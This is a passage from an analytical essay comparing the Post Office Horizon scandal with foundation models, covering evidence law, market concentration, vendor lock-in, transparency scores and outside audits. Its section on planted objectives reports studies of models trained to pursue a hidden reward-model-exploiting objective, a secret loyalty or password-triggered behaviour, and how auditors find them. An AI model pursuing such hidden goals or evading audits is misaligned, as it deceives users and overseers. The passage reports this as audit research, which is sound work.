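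Seven years after Fraser's ruling, Horizon is still in use across a network of more than 11,500 branches. For the invented hospital, disclosure made switching cheaper because much of the cost was testing. But the Post Office's main costs were building a replacement and moving the branches to it, and publishing Horizon's faults did little to reduce them.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Horizon was conventional software with rules written by programmers, so an engineer could trace a false shortfall to a particular piece of code, describe the fault in a log and correct it. A foundation model has no such rules, so a court could obtain every record an AI company holds and still not learn why its model made a mistake.

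The legal presumption that a computer was operating correctly also fits foundation models badly, because a language model can run exactly as its developer intended and still produce a false sentence. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, proposes treating probabilistic AI separately from rule-based software. It also wants prosecutors to acknowledge that errors by probabilistic AI are important evidence for the defence, and wants prosecutors and developers to bear the burden of proving reliability.

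In one respect, a foundation model is easier to check than Horizon was. Anyone with access to the model can give it the same kind of task a thousand times and count the errors, without knowing what causes them. Subpostmasters could not run such tests on Horizon. But an error rate cannot show whether the model was wrong in a particular case, and the test is useful only if the supplier still offers the version that produced the disputed output.

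The comparison with foundation models is closer for the people harmed. Subpostmasters did not choose Horizon and had no contract with Fujitsu, so they could not switch supplier or demand its records. Someone wrongly flagged for benefit fraud by an AI system would be in much the same position. However, the Post Office was unusual because it owned the system, was the supposed victim of the thefts and prosecuted the subpostmasters. Where separate organisations hold those roles, at least one of them may have less reason to defend the software.

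### The review of the presumption

Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption. It proposed that any reform cover evidence generated by software, explicitly including AI and algorithms, but exclude material that a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. The proposal is cautious partly because computer evidence appears in so many prosecutions, including routine driving cases, that a broad change could slow the courts. The ministry promised to publish a summary of the responses "in due course", but has not yet added one to its page.

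In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed abolishing the presumption that computers are reliable. Under her amendment, courts could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who supported the amendment, cited a letter from the minister saying that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. He pointed out that criminal courts in both countries still functioned. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, asked how defendants could make a case without proper access to the system. She warned that the presumption would breed distrust of the law now that AI routinely produces false information. According to Parallel Parliament, Chakrabarti withdrew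 the amendment after the minister indicated a preference for changing the Criminal Procedure Rules instead.

Those rules may be too weak for the purpose. Arbuthnot noted that this approach would leave the presumption in place. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026), which writes the rules, had no item on computer evidence at its June meeting, but agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. If the same limit applies to computer evidence, new rules could help defendants obtain records earlier, but could not make prosecutors prove that a system works.

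American federal courts may go further. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) has proposed a rule for machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. If the same evidence would count as expert testimony when given by a person, the party offering it would have to show that it passes the reliability test for expert testimony. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments. Under such a rule, the prosecution would have to show that an AI system's output was reliable even if the defendant had not found a fault in the system.

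## The foundation model market since 2023

The Post Office said it kept paying Fujitsu partly because no other supplier could provide the services. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) warned that buyers of the strongest AI models could end up with as little choice. Vipra and Korinek argued that this market tends towards natural monopoly, in which one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, whose AI products used the same models, took 69% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023.

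### Why one supplier might win

Training a model is expensive, but answering one more question with it costs very little. Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. Suppose a company spends $100 million on training and $10 a year serving each customer. To recover its costs within a year, it must charge each customer $110 if it has 1 million customers, but only $11 if it has 100 million. With 100 million customers and a price of $20, it makes $900 million that year, while a rival with the same costs and 1 million customers loses $90 on each if it matches that price.

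As training costs rise, the market has room for fewer companies unless demand grows as fast. For example, suppose 100 million customers each pay $20, leaving $1 billion a year after running costs. That would pay for ten models at $100 million each, but only one at $1 billion. If the number of customers also grew tenfold, the market could support ten models at the higher cost.

Vipra and Korinek describe several other advantages for a company that is already ahead. The same model can plan holidays and check code, so its owner can spread the training cost over many industries. Conversations with users supply more training data. Early leaders have secured scarce chips and researchers. Technology companies that own data, cloud platforms or office software can use them to favour their own models. They expected these advantages to matter most at the frontier, among the most capable models of the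 day, and predicted intense competition among weaker models.

A year later, Korinek and Vipra (2024) described a very different market in *Concentrating Intelligence*. They counted 16 developers whose models had overtaken the original GPT-4. One of them, Elon Musk's xAI, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. On a website where users compare two answers and vote for the better one, the top model had only a 57.7% chance of beating the fourth-ranked one.

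Korinek and Vipra still thought the market might tip towards one company or a few. They considered network effects weak, since a ChatGPT user gains little when others join, but they thought users' inertia made a leader much harder to displace. They also raised a new concern, an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a company with better models can use them to develop the next generation faster and pull further ahead. Fierce competition gave them little reassurance about the long run, because companies in many digital platform markets also competed fiercely for years before mounting losses drove most of them out.

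### Shorter leads, higher costs

GPT-4 topped the capability index of the research group Epoch AI for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

First place continued to change hands in 2026. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led an Anthropic model by one point and a Google model by two, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Anthropic then took the lead with Claude Opus 4.6, The Decoder reported, and Google took it with Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to the newsletter item *Gemini Takes the Lead*. Both models came out in February.

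A company can stay in front by replacing its own models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the Artificial Analysis index in June, and its Claude Opus 5 took over later in the summer. On 1 September another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, was first with 66 points, while the best models from OpenAI and xAI scored 61 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Anthropic's position depended on the test. On Epoch AI's index, Fable 5 was slightly behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, although the gap was much smaller than the margin of error.

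These rankings are good evidence that GPT-4's lead did not lock in the market. They are weaker evidence about the intelligence feedback loop because they mostly compare released models. A company that used a stronger unreleased model to speed up its own research would not rank first until it released the results.

The claim about rising costs has held up better. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). That includes the cost of serving customers, so only part of it is a fixed cost like the one in the example. Even so, a newcomer would need far more money than xAI did in 2023.

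Few companies now seem willing to enter the market for closed models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through a single connection. The number of companies offering closed models on OpenRouter stayed at ten from April to December 2025, while the number offering open-weight models rose to 75. Some independent developers have also stopped trying to compete. In March 2024, for example, Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Korinek and Vipra think an important reason for such deals was an awareness that the market could support only a few companies.

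### What falling prices show

The price of a given level of performance has fallen quickly. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost $77 in a year and $6 in two. Earlier estimates varied with the test and the level of performance. Those collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold a year, on one set of competition mathematics problems, to 1,000-fold.

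This is what Vipra and Korinek expected behind the frontier, so it doesn't refute their argument about the best models. Prices at the frontier have followed a different pattern. The Decoder reported that Anthropic launched Fable 5 at twice the price per unit of text of Opus 4.8, its previous best model, and that Fable 5 scored 5.7% higher. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price developers paid on OpenRouter stayed roughly constant during 2025 because developers kept moving to better models. Suppliers of closed models rarely changed a model's price after launch.

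Customers also pay a large premium for closed models. Open-weight models on OpenRouter cost about 90% less than closed models with the same test scores, yet closed models kept most of the usage. The tests may not measure differences that matter to customers, or customers may be paying for support, privacy and a familiar name. Either way, a supplier can charge more than the cheapest competitor and keep most of its business.

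Falling prices affect lock-in most among customers who are satisfied with today's quality. A firm that uses a model to sort its mail, for example, can soon get the same performance elsewhere for much less, but firms that always need the best model still have only a few suppliers.

### Who switches, and between which models

Usage on OpenRouter changed even faster than the rankings. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025. The ten most popular models in December accounted for about 60% of usage, and none had existed in February. In programming, the largest category, developers moved from one Claude model to the next until xAI's cheap Grok Code Fast 1 became the most used.

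*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of the same marketplace, suggests that much of this movement was between versions of the same product. It compared usage before and after three releases. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, but usage of rival models did not obviously change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without visibly taking users from other models, apparently because it attracted new uses.

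Claude's users stayed even though a cheaper model had better scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens (the word fragments by which suppliers charge), while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25. On one coding test, Claude scored 60.4% without its extended reasoning mode and Gemini scored 72.9%. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the test did not measure, or that brand and close integration with coding tools kept its users. The usage data fit both explanations, and only the second resembles lock-in. The later success of Grok Code Fast 1 suggests that any lock-in among these programmers was weak.

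Using several competing suppliers at once, or multihoming, should make it easier to leave any one of them. Fradkin found that popular apps on OpenRouter used a mix of models, but an app's total can look mixed even if each of its users sticks to one model. Demirer and colleagues later studied individual firms, using records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to nearly half in mid-2025. But most firms using several models put more than 90% of their usage through one, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation.

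Neither dataset measures dependence on a supplier very well. Almost all the widely used models on Azure in that period came from OpenAI, so a firm could count as multihoming while buying everything from one developer. A firm that used OpenAI through Azure and Claude through Amazon would appear in the Azure data to have only one supplier. OpenRouter exists to make switching easy, and it mainly attracts young firms and app developers. A bank that has spent two years building around one model is unlikely to behave like these users.

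Surveys can exaggerate multihoming in the same way. *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026), an opinion piece by an entrepreneur, reports in a chart that 81% of large companies run three or more families of models, up from 68%. The caption credits only Messer and names no survey. Even if the figure is right, a company that runs three families may do nearly all its work with one. A second model would help the hospital in the earlier example only if staff had already tested it on discharge letters and connected it to the patient records.

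### Defaults and the search experiment

Many ordinary users take whichever model is already on their device rather than comparing models on a marketplace. Web search provides unusually good evidence of how much this matters. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,354 American desktop users and recorded their searches with a browser extension. At the start, 96% searched mostly on Google.

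The researchers asked one group to choose a default search engine and helped them set it up. Only 1.2% of the Google users chose Microsoft's Bing, which suggests that the effort of switching was not the main obstacle.

Another group could earn $10 by using Bing for two weeks, and 58% of its Google users accepted. When the researchers then asked those who had switched to choose freely, 33% stayed with Bing. Two-thirds of those who stayed said it was better than they had expected. They had been free to try Bing for years but hadn't because their opinion of it was too low.

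A third group was offered $10 to change their default to Bing for two days, and nobody reminded them to change it back. Of those who accepted, 60% were still using Bing after two weeks and 46% after two months. Among those who kept it, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy.

From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that the direct cost of switching is negligible, but that 34% of users persistently pay no attention to their choice. If people paid attention, knew how good both products were and could switch without effort, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24%. Google would still have most of the market because most people prefer it. Making Bing the default everywhere would add 39 percentage points to its share but leave many people with a search engine they liked less, a loss the researchers value at $73 per person per year.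 They estimate that it would be better to start everyone on Bing and offer a choice later, which would cut Google's share by 15 percentage points and leave users about as well off.

The study also offers evidence on whether user data entrenches a leader. The researchers used Bing's records to estimate how much its results would improve if it had all of Google's data on searches and clicks. The share of results pages on which users clicked would rise only from 23.5% to 24.8%. This estimate rests on stronger assumptions than the experiment does, and search data differs from the data that developers use to train models. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a lead in data always produces a lead in quality. Korinek and Vipra also think that user data is not the main source of improvement in foundation models.

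People have to use an AI assistant for a while to judge it, as they do with a search engine. Assistants may become harder to leave if they store a user's past conversations and preferences. However, ChatGPT gained its early lead without being the default on anyone's phone. Defaults may therefore help Google, Microsoft and Apple catch up with OpenAI as much as they help any company stay ahead.

### The Google remedies and AI assistants

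Google spends about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and phones. In 2024 a federal court in Washington ruled that Google was a monopolist and had acted anticompetitively. The judge, Amit Mehta, then had to decide what to do about search and whether Google could use the same contracts to promote its Gemini assistant.

Mehta's September 2025 decision bars Google from exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, its Chrome browser or the Gemini app, and requires it to share some search data with qualifying competitors. Google can still pay phone makers and browser companies for default placement, but a December 2025 order limited default contracts, including those for AI apps, to one year. Google has appealed.

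A phone maker can therefore offer a rival assistant alongside Gemini, and rivals can bid for the default position every year. But Google can outbid most of them, and the search experiment suggests that a default is valuable mainly because users never try the alternative. The ban on exclusive contracts will help little if users don't open a rival's preinstalled app. The data-sharing rule may matter more for assistants that search the web than for Bing, which is already a large search engine.

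### Chips and cloud capacity

All the leading developers need chips, and most need other companies' data centres. In February 2024 the bank Wells Fargo estimated that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the chips most developers use for training. That figure, which Korinek and Vipra cite, excludes other kinds of AI chip, such as those Google designs for itself. Amazon and Microsoft were also working on their own. But demand still exceeded supply, according to Epoch AI's overview of the chip market, updated in November 2026.

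When chips are scarce, the seller decides who gets them first. In 2024, US competition officials were reportedly worried about how Nvidia allocated its chips and about CUDA, its programming platform. Developers that have written their software for CUDA find it harder to switch chip makers, much as programmers in the 1990s found it hard to leave the Windows interface. Google can train Gemini on its own chips, but a newcomer without tens of billions of dollars doesn't have that option.

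Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the three large cloud providers, and all three also develop or invest in models. Korinek and Vipra worried about exclusive deals between cloud providers and model developers. Microsoft was then OpenAI's only cloud provider, and they thought it could use that position to stifle OpenAI once Microsoft had competing models of its own.

Some of these arrangements have since loosened for customers. According to Demirer and colleagues, Anthropic's models are now available through all three clouds, although Gemini is still available only through Google. Anthropic's wider availability makes it easier to change models without changing clouds, but the money may still go to the same cloud company. A firm that moves from OpenAI to Anthropic within Azure remains just as dependent on Microsoft for computing. European law on switching between cloud providers addresses part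 of that problem.

### Whether AI makes it easier to leave

AI tools can write and translate code, so they may reduce the cost of leaving any software supplier, including an AI company. Sobrado (2026), in *AI Just Broke Vendor Lock-in*, claims that migrations used to be so painful that suppliers could be lazy, and that customers can now bargain harder because AI does the tedious work. Messer thinks lock-in will move to the software around the model, which AI companies will use to try to hold customers, as Oracle did with databases. Oracle's customers wrote decades of business rules in a language that ran only on Oracle's products, so leaving meant rewriting them.

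Both are opinion pieces and can't replace measured costs from real migrations. They are compatible, though, because AI can make it cheaper to rewrite old code while companies build new systems that are just as closely tied to one supplier.

How much AI lowers the cost of switching depends on what that cost consists of. The hypothetical hospital would have had to spend £150,000 on new connections and retraining, and £250,000 on testing, to gain £300,000 over three years. Suppose programming made up £100,000 of the first sum, and AI tools cut that part by 80%. The total would fall from £400,000 to £320,000, and the hospital would still not switch. It would switch if AI also halved the cost of testing, bringing the total to £195,000. But then the hospital would be relying on one AI system to test whether another was safe for patients, and it would need some way to check the test results.

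The Post Office's experience is another reason to be cautious about the claim that AI makes software easier to replace. AI might have made a replacement for Horizon cheaper to program, but the Post Office would still have had to decide what the new system should do and move its branches onto it. The claim is strongest for small firms with ordinary software and data they can export, and weakest where mistakes are dangerous or many people have to change how they work.

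### Where newcomers can still compete

Entry is easiest in the business of running open-weight models for customers. The number of companies doing this on OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and more than 20 of them offered some of the same models, so a customer can switch companies without changing models. Developers of models behind the frontier also face strong competition, partly because open-weight models are close behind the frontier. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models that run on a consumer graphics card trail it by a year or less.

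The companies at the frontier can overtake one another, but it is much less clear that a new one could join them. Competition among three or four companies protects customers from being stuck with a single supplier, but it protects them less from practices that all the companies share, such as keeping their training data secret. This competition could also end quickly if investors stopped covering the companies' losses.

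Competition is also weaker in particular uses than in the market as a whole. Demirer and colleagues measured this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. It is 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four equal companies. For translation it was close to 8,000, about what it would be if one company had 89% of the market. For programming, health and marketing it was between 3,000 and 5,000. These figures come from one marketplace and do not measure whether customers could switch suppliers, but a translation firm may have fewer practical alternatives than the number of available models suggests.

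The markets for chips and large cloud platforms look hardest to enter, because a competitor needs factories or data centres as well as a better design. Default positions on phones and in office software look next hardest to win, since few companies control them and many users never change them. A developer with a better model can win over programmers on OpenRouter within weeks, but it will probably still have to rent computing power from a company that sells a rival model.

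## What outsiders can learn about a closed model

Competition between AI developers has narrowed their leads over one another and cut prices, but most still say little about how they make their models. Anyone with an account can test a released model, but only the developer can say what the training data contained or let an outsider examine the parameters. Even the developer can't answer some questions about the model's behaviour.

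### A hundred questions about disclosure

The most systematic record of what developers publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers in the United States started in 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a question about the company or its flagship model, and a satisfactory public answer earns one point. Thirty-four questions cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its test results and release; and 36 cover what happens once people use it. For example, one question asks for the five largest sources of licensed training data, and another for the five largest government contracts.

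Companies earn points for disclosure, not good conduct, so reporting a large carbon footprint earns the same point as reporting a small one. Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed in 89.4% of cases. The companies could then correct the results or add information, which raised their scores by an average of 9.71 points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much work it puts into replying.

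IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index. Writer and AI21 Labs, two smaller firms that sell mainly to businesses, scored 72 and 66. The companies with the best-known models did much worse, with Anthropic at 46, Google at 41 and OpenAI at 35. xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

Companies disclosed the least about training data. On questions about its size, its make-up and outsiders' access to it, they earned 15% of the available points on average, and eight of the 13 earned none. They earned 25% on how much people use their models and for what, 26% on computing power, and 29% on the models' impact, which includes questions about who the users are. Only IBM and Writer said what their models had cost to build, about $10 million and $7–8 million respectively. The argument that rising training costs favour a single supplier therefore relies heavily on outside estimates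 for the models most relevant to it.

Some of these gaps make published test results hard to interpret. Twelve companies reported how capable their models were, but none adequately disclosed how much the training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on a test's questions may do well on the test but badly at the task it is meant to measure. Six companies also had no published system for numbering versions and retiring old ones. Their customers may find it hard to tell whether the model that produced a disputed answer is still the one on offer.

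A developer can release a model's parameters without being open about anything else. Among developers of open-weight models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

### Why the average fell

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. The researchers changed both the questions and the companies in 2025, so that year's average isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

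*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 14 developers on the same 100 indicators as in 2023, the index's first year. The main change was that companies now submitted their own reports, which made new information public on 16.6 indicators on average. Much of the improvement in 2024 therefore came from real disclosure, although companies disclosed the information because the researchers asked for it.

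In 2025 Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new indicators, changed 36 and left nine as they were. They also made some questions stricter. A developer could previously earn a point by describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. The four companies new to the index averaged only 21.5.

Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and six of them have been in all three.

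| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |

The average for these nine fell from about 55 to 49, a drop of 6 points rather than 17. The six companies scored every year averaged 7 points higher in 2025 than in 2023, even though the questions had become harder. Small changes mean little when so many questions are new, so the falls at Amazon, Anthropic and Google are weak evidence that those companies became more secretive.

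The falls at OpenAI, Meta and Mistral are too large to dismiss in the same way, although Mistral's has other possible causes. Mistral did not submit a report in 2025, so Wan and colleagues compiled one from public documents, and reports compiled that way scored about half as high as those the companies submitted. Mistral's flagship model had also changed from open-weight to closed.

The clearest evidence that companies are disclosing less comes from facts they used to publish. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power, but in 2025 it named no supplier. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta had given the type and number of chips it used for an earlier model, but for Llama 4 it gave only the chip type and total hours of use, and it published no technical report. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*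 (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit reports for the index also fell, from 74% to 30%.

The companies that sell mainly to other businesses were the most open, and they earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing what goes into their models. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand this information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into a product. If that is right, the hospital that could not afford to test a rival model might have got better documents by choosing a supplier such as IBM, though it would have had to give up the strongest models.

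### What testing from outside can miss

Much of what a company publishes can be wrong. An independent expert needed access to the error log to refute the Post Office's assurances about Horizon. The transparency index has no equivalent check, because its researchers score what companies say without testing the models.

Other reviews of developers' documents have the same limit. AI companies publish reports, called system cards, on a model's abilities and safety tests. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and others from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the reporting is, but does not evaluate the models themselves.

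Most outsiders who evaluate a closed model have only black-box access, meaning they can send it inputs and read its outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is too little for a serious inspection. They want auditors to be able to inspect a model's parameters and internal activity (white-box access) and to see material from outside the model, including training data, code and the developer's own test results.

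Black-box testing can easily miss rare faults. Suppose the hospital's model drops a dose from one discharge letter in 10,000. If the staff test 1,000 letters, they have only about a 10% chance of seeing the fault. They would need to test about 30,000 letters to have a 95% chance. These figures assume that the test letters resemble the real ones. If the fault appears only when two particular medicines occur together, and no test letter contains both, repeating the tests will not reveal it.

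White-box access allows a more direct search. An auditor with the parameters can calculate which changes to a letter would make a missing dose more likely, and try those first. The auditor can also retrain a copy of the model. If a little retraining brings back a dangerous ability that the developer claimed to have removed, the developer had probably only suppressed it.

Black-box testers cannot easily separate a model from the software around it. When a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the model may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. The difference matters if the developer later sells access to the same model without the filter. Casper and colleagues add that outside tests can show that a model fails without showing why, which gives the developer little help in fixing it.

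Black-box tests are still useful. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. An evaluator can show that a model is capable of something by getting the model to do it, without seeing its parameters. Showing that a model will not do something is harder, because a tester who never sees the behavior may have used the wrong prompts.

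### The search for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested how much different kinds of access to a model help auditors. They gave a language model an unwanted objective and asked teams who knew nothing about that objective to investigate the model.

The objective concerned reward models, which developers often use during training to score another model's answers. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Marks and colleagues trained their model on invented documents about mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate even where it does not belong. They then trained it to exploit some of these mistakes, and it went on to exploit others that appeared only in the documents. This suggested that it had acquired a general objective of producing whatever it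 predicted a reward model would score highly, even if the user would not want it.

Four teams then looked for worrying behaviour and its cause. Three had the model's parameters and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, and it failed. The successful teams studied the model's internal activity, tried to provoke revealing answers and searched the training data.

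The result supports Casper and colleagues, but four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access helps. The unsuccessful team had neither the parameters nor the data, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. An open-weight release usually provides the parameters without the data. If searching the data made the difference, outsiders who download a model may be little better able to find such an objective than those who pay to use one.

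A larger and more recent test found less benefit from looking inside the model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. Tools for studying internal activity sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, especially those that used another model to write many varied prompts.

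This weakens the case that more access always produces a better audit. Outsiders may still need more than an account, because an expert might use the internal tools better than the agent did. The kind of fault may also matter. A loyalty that affects many answers will show up if the investigator asks enough different questions, but a behaviour that depends on a secret password may never appear. In both studies, the researchers had planted the fault, so they could tell when someone had found it. An auditor who finds nothing in a commercial model cannot check that result against a known answer.

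### What the developer cannot explain

An auditor who has all of a model's parameters still has to work out what the numbers inside it represent. As the model processes a sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers, and one number may help represent many unrelated ideas. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, have tried to separate these ideas. One common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the list from a few components at a time. Researchers then look for what the texts that activate a component have in common. If the texts all concern medicine doses, the component may represent doses.

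Researchers can test their idea of what a component does by strengthening or weakening it and checking whether the model's answers change as expected. But this explains only one component. The tool's reconstruction is also imperfect, so it misses some of what the model does, and the researcher's label may fit some texts better than others.

Developers face these limits too, even though they have the parameters, the training data and their own specialists. Partial understanding can still be useful. A monitor that reads a model's internal activity and detects most attempts at deception is worth having, even if nobody can trace each attempt through the network. But such a monitor would not help a defendant who needs to know why an AI system gave a particular answer.

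When a developer relies on a partial tool to monitor a model, someone else should check how often the tool is wrong. Only people with white-box access can do this, which is one reason partial tools make such access more valuable to outsiders.

### How Britain nearly lost its early access

Even a government can depend on developers' cooperation to examine a closed model. Britain founded the AI Security Institute in 2023, and according to Bloomberg it is the best-funded government body that regularly tests the most advanced models. Developers have usually let it test their models before release, but they do so voluntarily.

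In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before releasing it to approved partners on 1 September. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the FT said this was the first time a major model had been kept from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic gave no public explanation. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had only just begun testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks.

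The decision may not have been an isolated one. The institute had recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had examined them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and that a senior American official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. According to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

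The administration reversed the request within weeks, according to a Telegraph account cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. But when asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

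Commentators drew different lessons while the institute's access was in doubt. In *Britain can't ban its way to AI power*, Dacombe (2026) described the earlier arrangement as "a system of patronage" that depended on the goodwill of American companies and perhaps of the American government. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called any British strategy that relied on the AI Security Institute for more than two years "unserious". The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute that waits for companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing compulsory.

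Compelling access would help if a company preferred not to cooperate, but it would be less useful if the company's own government forbade it to share the model. Britain could then ban the sale of the model, but that would deprive British users of it without giving the testers access. The October reversal restored the institute's access but did not reduce its dependence.

Access to models before release also does not cover everything a developer has built. If a company kept its strongest model for internal use, a rule requiring outside tests before release would not apply to it.

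### The case for secrecy

Developers have some good reasons for withholding information. A company has little incentive to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model if a rival can copy the design. Anthropic answered 27 of the index's 100 questions by saying that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive position and intellectual property. Google declined to disclose information on 30 and sometimes gave more specific reasons. Google said details of training data could help someone poison the data by planting material that would corrupt the model. It also said figures for computing power, combined with the number of parameters and a summary of the data, could help rivals or criminals reconstruct its methods.

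The security argument for secrecy is strongest for a model's parameters. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters and retrain it to remove its safeguards. After Mythos Preview's performance in the simulated attack, few people would want every auditor to keep a copy of its parameters. Publishing the exact prompts that defeat a model's safeguards before the developer has fixed the problem could also help attackers.

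These arguments do not justify all the secrecy. Disclosing the approximate number of a model's users, or the electricity used to train it, is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. Google said it did not report environmental effects because the industry had no standard way to measure them, which is a reason to agree on one. Wan and colleagues point out that Anthropic and Google describe how they protect their models' parameters from theft. If companies can discuss their security measures in general terms without weakening them, they can probably discuss other sensitive subjects the same way.

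IBM earned every point for disclosing what went into its model, Granite 3.3, so a commercial developer can disclose this information in full. But Granite 3.3 cost only about $10 million, and its methods are probably worth less to competitors than those behind the strongest models. IBM's score is evidence that some companies can afford to be open, but weaker evidence that OpenAI or Google would lose no more than IBM by doing the same.

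Secrecy also protects companies from embarrassment and lawsuits. Wan and colleagues think copyright cases discourage developers from describing their training data. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. A company may believe that disclosure would help criminals and also know that it would help people who sue it, and outsiders cannot tell which reason led the company to withhold the information.

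Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that a model such as Mythos can be made transparent without being made widely available. It calls for independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. Auditors can see information that should not be public, just as financial auditors see accounts that a company keeps from its rivals.

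Casper and colleagues describe several ways to give auditors deep access without giving them a copy of the model. An auditor could write a program that studies the model's internal activity, send it to the developer's computers and receive only the results. For more sensitive work, the auditor could use an isolated machine on the developer's premises. Contracts could impose penalties for leaks. These arrangements take engineers' time. They reduce the risk of theft but don't eliminate it. They also let the developer see which faults the auditor is looking for, so an audit of a developer suspected of hiding something would need rules against interference.

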